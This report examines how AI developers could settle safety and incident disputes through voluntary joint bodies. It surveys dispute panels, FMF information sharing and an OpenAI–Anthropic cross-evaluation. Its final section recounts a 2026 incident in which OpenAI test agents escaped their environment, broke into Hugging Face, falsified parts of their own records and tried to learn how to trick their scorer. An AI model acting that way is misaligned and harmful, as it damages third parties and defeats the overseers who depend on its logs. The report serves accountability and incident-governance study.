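# Voluntary joint bodies for safety and incident disputes between AI developers: whether they are used, what deters use, and what makes them work

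## What is a non-binding mechanism for safety disputes between AI developers?

A non-binding mechanism is a procedure in which the parties to a dispute ask a neutral body for its view but have no legal duty to follow its findings or recommendations. Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a failure at one can harm a rival or a company it has no dealings with. In July 2026, models undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two companies in that position may disagree about what happened, who was at fault and what should change. They can use a non-binding mechanism, try to resolve the dispute privately, or go to court.

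Most of what is known about these procedures comes from outside AI. Construction firms, commercial mediators and government lawyers developed the rules and vocabulary. The AI literature has good material on what counts as an incident and who should be told about it, but very little on how two developers might argue about one. A "typical case" between AI developers is therefore reconstructed from other fields, and the cases below are hypothetical.

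### Dispute panels and incident review boards

The neutral body can take two forms. A dispute panel hears two or more parties who disagree, and issues a finding or proposes a settlement. An incident review board establishes what happened and recommends changes, without deciding who is liable. A panel can consider only the points in dispute, but a board has to reconstruct the whole sequence of events, including parts that nobody disputes because nobody has noticed them. One incident may need both, with the board reporting first and a panel then taking up whatever the companies still disagree about.

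The closest written model of a dispute panel is the International Chamber of Commerce's *Dispute Board Rules* (2015), which are meant for long contracts, most commonly in construction. The parties normally set up the board when they sign the contract, and they choose how much force its conclusions will have. A "dispute review board" issues recommendations, which are not binding at first but become final and binding if no party objects in writing within 30 days. If a party does object, the dispute goes to arbitration or to a court. A "dispute adjudication board" issues decisions that bind the parties on receipt, even while one of them contests the decision elsewhere.

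All of these duties depend on the contract, which is a problem for AI. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an essay from the mediation and arbitration firm JAMS, points out that an AI system can cross into an organisation that has no contract with the system's operator. Developers who wanted something like the construction model would have to sign an agreement while they were still on reasonable terms.

Incident review boards and dispute panels both fall in the middle of the scale lawyers use to classify ways of resolving disputes. The scale starts with informal talks between the parties alone, followed by mediation. The University at Buffalo School of Law defines mediation as a process in which a neutral person helps the parties look for an acceptable outcome but does not decide the case. Air University's *The Dispute Resolution Spectrum*, a chart from the US Air Force's college, places fact finding and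 non-binding arbitration between mediation and binding arbitration. An incident review board is close to fact finding, while a dispute panel is close to non-binding arbitration, where a neutral hears evidence and gives a decision that a party can reject in favour of a trial. ICC's *Arbitration Rules, Mediation Rules* (2026) describes binding arbitration as a formal procedure leading to a binding decision from a neutral tribunal. CEDR's *Other Dispute Resolution Processes*, from a British mediation provider, separates processes where the neutral makes a binding decision from those where the neutral only recommends or assists.

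Courts are at the opposite end of the range from non-binding mechanisms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, though this was a state suing a developer rather than one developer suing another. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

JAMS, which sells mediation services, thinks the industry now responds to incidents only by staying silent until they become too public, then turning to full litigation. It acknowledges that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation or a report to a regulator, and that when the facts call for an authoritative public determination, a court, regulator or independent inquiry has to make it. A neutral mediator could add joint technical sessions in which both companies' engineers build an account they trust, without putting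 trade secrets on the public record.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

AI developers have several channels for talking about safety, but these are not the same as a mechanism for handling disputes. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the non-profit safety body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people tend to confuse.

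Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant findings among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The findings move in several directions, usually before any particular event, and the purpose is collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the affected company's own technical, legal and security teams lead.

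Suppose that one developer's agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) gets into a second developer's servers, and the second developer believes that the first delayed telling it. Information sharing would let the two companies warn others about the weakness that the agent exploited. Incident reporting would notify an authority, if the event met the legal threshold. Incident response would remove the agent from the servers. None of these would resolve the complaint about the delay, because none gives anyone the job of hearing both companies and reaching a conclusion. The FMF members' voluntary sharing agreement of March 2025 does not provide a way to resolve it either, since the nine uses it permits for shared information do not include arguing a case against another member.

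Government guidance has the same gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. The last of these are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. None covers what to do when an affected party rejects the developer's account. Mandatory reporting does not reliably produce an independent account either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident.

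### What developers could disagree about

Developers may disagree about who caused an incident. For example, an agent built by one company might wipe a hospital's records while running in a test environment supplied by another, and each company might blame the other's half of the system. An incident review board is well suited to this kind of dispute, but finding the cause is hard. JAMS observes that only a few engineers on each side may understand the technical decisions involved. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a government workshop of May 2026 that AI systems may also give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things that still need clarifying.

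Definitions can decide such a case. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They treat an action as instructed even if an outsider planted the instruction in a web page that the agent read, and such an action does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A developer would therefore have good reason to look for a planted instruction, and the company that suffered the damage might well doubt that there was one.

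Developers may disagree about whether a disclosure was prompt and complete. For example, a developer might find in March that its model copied files from a competitor, tell the competitor in May, and leave out the logs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real dispute of this type, between a developer and a police force. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A panel could usefully decide whether the developer in such a dispute was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it, because the two faults have different remedies.

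A panel would need a standard to judge against, and the legal ones fit badly because they govern notice to authorities, not to the affected company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days under the EU's AI Act, depending on the harm, and of 15 days under California's law, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The voluntary federal practices fit better. As summarized in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they call for notifying every party whose systems the agent compromised, even one that was not the final target, and for sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders.

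A dispute over whether a model was safe to release looks like the least promising type for either body. For example, one developer might launch a model after its own tests find no serious danger, and a competitor's researchers might say that it can walk an amateur through making a pathogen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents broadly, as events that did or could have caused harm, but a dispute over a release may involve no event at all. The panel would have to judge a forecast, probably in a hurry, and on evidence that mostly belongs to one side.

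Developers may disagree about whether a company broke a shared commitment. For example, a developer might promise to let an outside auditor test its safety controls but show the auditor only one of its five models, and a competitor might call that a breach. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not specify what an auditor must test. The accord's text could not settle the example above, so a panel would have to write part of the standard while deciding the case. The Federal Trade Commission may still provide a backstop (an outside authority, insurer or customer that acts when a company ignores a voluntary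 body). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the view that the commission could punish companies that break public promises.

Cases will not always fit one type. Sidhu and colleagues stress that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, so two companies may first have to settle what kind of dispute they have.

### The steps of a case

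A case begins when somebody refers a question to the body in writing. Under the ICC's rules, the parties have only a "disagreement" until a formal referral, and the board may encourage them to resolve it themselves or help them informally. The referral turns the disagreement into a "dispute" and obliges the board to reach a conclusion.

The other side then has to consent. Parties to a construction contract consent in advance by signing it. Developers without a prior agreement would have to consent case by case, and the company with the most to lose from a finding could decline.

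In the construction model, each side files a statement and documents, and the board can hold hearings. In an AI case, the company under review would hold most of the evidence, including logs, training records and the model itself. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors cover evaluations rather than disputes, but the assessors depend on the company in the same way. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak to. A dispute panel working under those terms could miss the decisive document even if it acted honestly.

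The finding should have a time limit so that a slow panel can't delay the dispute indefinitely. If an ICC review board misses its limit, the dispute moves on to arbitration or court.

After that the parties respond, and somebody decides what to publish. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, proposes a sensible division of rights for these two steps. The company may correct errors, supply further evidence and point out details that would be dangerous to publish, but it may not suppress a finding because it dislikes the wording. An independent reviewer decides what to leave out, and the published version still records the conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and the company's disagreement. Publication creates legal risk for the company even on fair terms because, as Hoefer warns, a candid account of what engineers knew and when is as useful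 to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety team. The usual answer is a limited-use protection, a rule that information given to the body may not be used for other purposes against whoever provided it.

### Three senses of "non-binding"

When people call a mechanism non-binding or voluntary, they may mean that companies are free not to join it, that members are free not to take part in a particular case, or that the parties to a case are free not to follow the finding. Some existing procedures allow only one or two of these freedoms.

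| Procedure | Joining | Taking part in a case | Following the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Free choice | Free choice; a party can leave at any time | Free choice, until the parties sign a settlement |
| ICC dispute review board | Free choice, by contract | A duty under the contract | Free choice for a party that objects within 30 days; otherwise a duty |
| ICC dispute adjudication board | Free choice, by contract | A duty under the contract | A duty from the day of receipt |
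| Binding arbitration | Free choice, by agreement | A duty under the agreement | A duty that courts can enforce |

*Comparing ADR Processes*, a US government guide, describes mediation as a process in which the parties can walk out and control the outcome, while the mediator manages only the conversation.

The distinction matters for the two worries that companies are supposed to have. Fear of delay is mainly about taking part, because a company that must answer every complaint can lose weeks to a competitor's weak case. Doubt about enforcement is about the result. A design can ease one worry without easing the other, for instance by obliging members to answer complaints quickly while leaving them free to reject the finding. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body, tentatively called SAFA, is modelled on the self-regulator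 of American stockbrokers. "Voluntary" could turn out to mean any of the three things in SAFA's case.

### What would count as use

A joint body can have a charter and members yet never hear a case. Its use is better measured by counting not only the cases companies file but also those the other side accepts, those the panel completes and the findings the parties act on. Suppose that companies file 20 cases in a year, the other side accepts 12, the panel completes 10 and the parties act on the findings in 3. The other side did not consent to eight of the cases filed. Only two accepted cases went unfinished, which suggests that delay is not the main problem. The parties acted on the findings in only 3 of the 10 completed cases, as one would expect if findings carried no weight.

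"Acted on" is the hardest of the four to establish, because a company can welcome a recommendation and then do nothing. GovAI wants developers to plan fixes for failures and someone to check later that they made the changes. A voluntary body would need a similar check before it could claim any effect.

Low numbers of filings are also ambiguous. The ICC values helping parties settle by themselves as much as issuing a conclusion, so a panel may receive few filings because its existence keeps companies talking to each other, or because everybody has forgotten it. Telling which is true requires knowing how many disagreements there were and, for an incident review board, how many incidents it could have examined. One-off reviews, in which a company invites outsiders to look into its own incident on its own terms, need to be counted separately. They are some evidence that the company will tolerate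 scrutiny, but they are not cases in a joint body, because no other company could have brought them.

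## Which joint bodies do AI developers have, and what have they used them for?

Frontier developers have several joint bodies, which they use mainly to exchange security findings and write shared guidance. There is no public record of two developers taking a disagreement to any of them. The evidence concerns AI companies themselves, but most of it is their own descriptions of how they cooperate, and outsiders have confirmed very little of it.

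### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The FMF, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, has the longest record of the bodies discussed here. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the FMF had put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations. He also said that all six members were party to its information-sharing agreement, which dates from March 2025.

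According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year preparing the agreement with the companies' experts and lawyers. They worked out what members could share and which legal protections they needed. The forum also tried sharing information on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

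Members can share three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a weakness to poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and members can share who might be behind them and how they work. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A member could use this last category to tell competitors that its own model has such a capability. None of the three covers a member's conduct, such as warning others too late or releasing a model too early.

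The agreement also restricts what a recipient can do with the information. The nine permitted uses listed by the Frontier Model Forum are:

- improving threat detection
- making model development safer
- preparing incident response plans
- designing safety evaluations
- strengthening safeguards
- doing safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for anomalous behaviour or misuse
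- finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

The permitted uses are narrow. For example, a company may use what it learns to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to improve its model generally.

This protection limits shared information to nine uses. The forum argues, with good reason, that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. But the protection would leave a dispute panel short of evidence, because none of the nine uses covers arguing a case against another member. If the forum added a panel, it would need a separate rule on what the panel could see, or members would have to disclose everything twice.

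The forum has published less about how the system works. It built what it calls a legal and technical architecture for confidential exchange, meant to protect intellectual property and keep the companies within antitrust law. More than a year after the members signed, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so the forum was evidently still worried about the legal position.

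### What members shared in the first year

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum used this material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It also produced datasets for testing how models respond to these prompts. In May 2026, the forum said the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

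These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. The forum did not say how many items were shared, describe any specific cases or identify which members had contributed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, wrote in 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were "unclear". The later progress update leaves most of those details unclear.

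Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous, but that doesn't explain why the totals are missing. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of findings exchanged or the number of members that had contributed at least one.

The update also describes no procedure for disagreements. Suppose one member reports a flaw in another's model, and the second replies that the flaw is trivial. The forum has relayed the finding, which may be all the first member wanted. But if the first member thinks the flaw should delay a release, it has no public procedure for disputing the reply.

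The forum sees a role for itself in learning from near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It argues that many of them will fall below the threshold for formal incident reporting and are better suited to voluntary sharing. A member could describe its near miss to competitors, who could then fix the same weakness in their own systems. This is useful, but it provides only the company's own account, which an incident review board would have to check against logs and witnesses.

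The forum plans to widen the exchange by piloting sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants more channels to governments. The obvious missing company is xAI, which develops the Grok models. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly visible evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data or model failures with industry partners. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He has a point about information channels, which he was discussing, but adding members to such a channel does not turn it into a panel that can settle disputes.

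### Cooperation against outsiders

The clearest recorded use of the forum concerns companies outside it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale and violates the terms of service of the teacher's owner.

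Meserole argues on safety grounds for treating this as a shared threat. The student model can acquire the teacher model's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the student if it is then released openly. The three companies also have a commercial reason to treat it as a shared threat, since each loses money and its lead when a competitor copies its model. All three complained separately in February 2026, OpenAI in a letter to a congressional committee and Google and Anthropic in their own publications, and by early April they were sharing what they knew.

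The companies handled a related grievance among themselves very differently, with Anthropic both making the accusation and imposing the penalty. In August 2025 it barred OpenAI from its tools. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, while building new GPT models, in breach of Anthropic's terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Both companies were members of the forum and had signed the sharing agreement five months earlier.

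Developers may cooperate against outsiders but avoid judging one another. Both cases fit this pattern, as does the agreement, which covers attacks and model flaws but not members' behaviour. When members share information about an outsider, none of them risks an embarrassing finding.

But a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference may be that Anthropic acted alone because it didn't need help, not because it feared a neutral opinion. Anthropic knew who its customer was and could cut off access itself, whereas a company trying to detect copying by someone who hides their identity may need data from its competitors. Two cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, especially when one rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources and the other on an allegation.

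### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

Developers have agreed to test each other's models at least once. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. They did this directly rather than through the forum.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's already public models through the ordinary developer APIs, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other's tests could run. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, in which it ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the largest part of the work, a Claude-based agent played the user in simulated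 situations, and another Claude model scored the conversations. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but it saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and this sometimes included encouraging apparent delusions. The report's summary rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but its main text groups o4-mini with the GPT models as worse on many measures.

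OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for two Claude models. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, and both matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused as much as 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

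Neither company treated the results as a ranking, and they were right not to. Anthropic's testing software suited Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all the transcripts. Some tests also put the company that wrote them at a disadvantage. OpenAI built its instruction-following test from attacks aimed at its own models, so it expected Claude to do well, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A dispute panel that relied on either company's tests would get results skewed in the same ways. It would need tests that both sides had accepted beforehand, or an outside laboratory to run the tests.

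Both companies' responses were friendly. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, and that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, was substantially better on sycophancy and misuse. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for new evidence about Anthropic's own models and reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Neither half of the exercise delayed a release, because the models were already on the market, and both companies had released newer ones by the time they published their findings.

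The exercise also had no way to settle a disagreement. If OpenAI had rejected a finding, nobody would have had the job of deciding who was right. The companies did exchange results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, which resembles the right of reply a good panel would give. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for helping to facilitate the exercise, but they don't describe him as a judge of the results.

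Neither company committed to a second round. OpenAI wrote that better shared tooling would make "future iterations" easier and that laboratories should "continue to hold each other accountable". Anthropic was less enthusiastic and expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. The main burden, then, was staff time. Anthropic did not complain that OpenAI had treated it unfairly or leaked anything, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a more formal body.

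The exercise shows that two rivals can examine each other's products and publish unflattering results. The conditions were easy because both companies had consented and faced scrutiny, and nobody was asking for compensation or a delay. A company accused of causing an incident would be in a much harder position.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives its purpose as developing and sharing open tools for protecting software and AI agents. "Open" here includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In its founding statement, the alliance also asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them.

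The alliance has well over 100 members, including Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mistral and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not joined by October 2026, according to Tech.eu. They are four of the FMF's six members, and without them the alliance lacks most of the companies likely to be involved in a frontier safety dispute.

Their reasons for not joining are not public. Hostility to open models might explain why Anthropic hasn't joined, since it had not signed an industry letter supporting them when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported on the letter in late July. Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed it and have released open-weight models, so hostility doesn't explain their absence. They may object to a body that a major supplier started, prefer the forum they already have, or not have got round to joining.

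At a conference in Prague, a questioner asked Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, whether the alliance was only symbolic and whether members would share information with rivals. Weatherford replied that its success depended on the people who took part, and he pointed to how many companies had joined. He conceded that market pressures would always lead somebody to ask whether sharing was best for their own company. Asked about OpenAI's absence, he said that a number of big companies had not signed up and that hundreds of applicants were waiting for vetting, without saying whether OpenAI was one of them.

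A long membership list is a weak answer to the charge, because joining takes little commitment and companies can join for publicity or to support the alliance's position on regulation. Better evidence would be a warning that one member gave another, or a flaw that several members fixed together. The alliance can fairly point to the tools its members have contributed for testing agents, checking their identity and scanning code, but a company can publish a tool without revealing anything about its own failures.

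The alliance does have one proposal that comes close to an incident review board. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, asked for comments on guidelines called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange), which an alliance working group was drafting. As ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026) describes the draft, it has four parts:

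- collecting and analysing AI incidents and near misses in confidence
- notifying affected parties
- identifying failures of control that keep recurring
- publishing recommendations based on the evidence

SAFE would go further than the FMF's published arrangements because it would include analysing incidents and publishing recommendations. Hugging Face helped with the first draft, so at least one contributor has itself been affected by an incident. The proposal still falls short of a joint review board for frontier developers. None of its four parts covers hearing disputes between companies, and developers outside the alliance would have no obvious reason to hand over their logs.

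In September, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance was joining it. Having a more neutral host may reassure companies that would hesitate to send details of a failure to a body run by Nvidia, but it is not yet clear whether this will be enough to bring in the absent developers.

### No standing panel on the public record

No frontier developer has publicly announced a standing dispute panel or joint incident review board with its competitors, and developers' other joint arrangements do not serve either purpose. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, launched in 2024 to make AI applications more secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). In November 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among seven companies that signed a text in Paris supporting independent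 assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports, but so far they have concentrated on each company's own arrangements. Under the dates they set in December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and each aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones creates a body that one signatory could ask to examine another. SAFA is still a plan, which Google, OpenAI and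 Anthropic hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Membership is a further problem. The table shows which of eight large companies belonged to the three main arrangements in late 2026.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
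| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three bodies includes all eight developers. The accord is the only one that includes both Anthropic and xAI, and it has no procedure for hearing a dispute between them over an incident.

The public record may be incomplete. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* listed only the announcement, the progress update and an issue brief. It did not list the agreement itself, which could well contain a clause on disputes between signatories. Developers may also have named a mediator in private contracts, or settled complaints in a phone call between two heads of security. A panel that worked in complete confidence might leave no public record.

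No developer is publicly known to have filed a case with a joint panel. This is little evidence of whether developers would use one, because they have had no such panel available. They also lacked a common body when the Hugging Face incident crossed from one company to another. OpenAI belonged to the FMF, but Hugging Face did not, and Nvidia had not yet launched the Open Secure AI Alliance.

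## How was the Hugging Face incident handled without a joint review board?

OpenAI and Hugging Face handled the July 2026 incident by contacting each other directly, and each investigated with specialists it had hired. OpenAI then invited two outside research groups to study part of the incident. The incident is the clearest public case of one AI developer's systems harming another AI company. The public record is unusually detailed, but most of it comes from OpenAI or from reviewers who depended on OpenAI for their data.

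### From the attack to the reports

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the agents.

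According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in and had found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. The two companies were evidently investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

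| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack ends | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 8 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside reviewers | 16 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the reviewers publish their reports | 44 |

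OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the reports followed 37 days after that. A joint board could hardly have sped up the identification, because the companies made the connection the same day they compared evidence. A shared channel for warnings might have saved up to three days, if Hugging Face had already found the hostname when OpenAI first wrote on 17 July. Nobody needed a neutral body to decide whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI admitted they were its own.

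It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have stopped its agents earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a run of the same cybersecurity test that later produced the attack, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

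OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Hugging Face would have good reason to ask whether restarting the tests on 7 July was reasonable, given what OpenAI's staff knew by then. The outside reviewers had no mandate to examine that decision, but an incident review board could have done so by interviewing the people who made it and reading the alerts they had seen.

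### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI chose the reviewers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked two non-profits to review the incident: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had been urging companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and to have outsiders investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR published that proposal on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

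*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the agreement covered: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged them to misbehave. Six of these resemble questions from METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out other questions in the proposal, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

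The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much weaker report. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI supplied about 200 more when they asked, and gave them the agents' full message board late on the last day. In their first draft, the reviewers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

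OpenAI invited the reviewers back on 5 August, and they used part of that visit to test how complete their data was. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, but succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the reviewers had seen roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search, for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

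The extra data changed the reviewers' findings as well as their confidence in them. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they saw were small and easy to spot, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. A board with a strict two-day limit would have based its findings on a selected fraction of the evidence, and it might not have realised how small that fraction was.

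The review was still fairly quick, taking 28 days from the agreement to publication. OpenAI's rounds of comments and redactions took roughly ten of those days, though OpenAI was also gathering more transcripts for part of that time. A joint board could save a few days by setting deadlines for a company's comments, but it would probably still need the repeat visits.

Outside reviewers also corrected OpenAI's early account of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI had said the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI classifier judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers did not have time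 to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are right, hiding the solutions better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

### What the reviewers could not check

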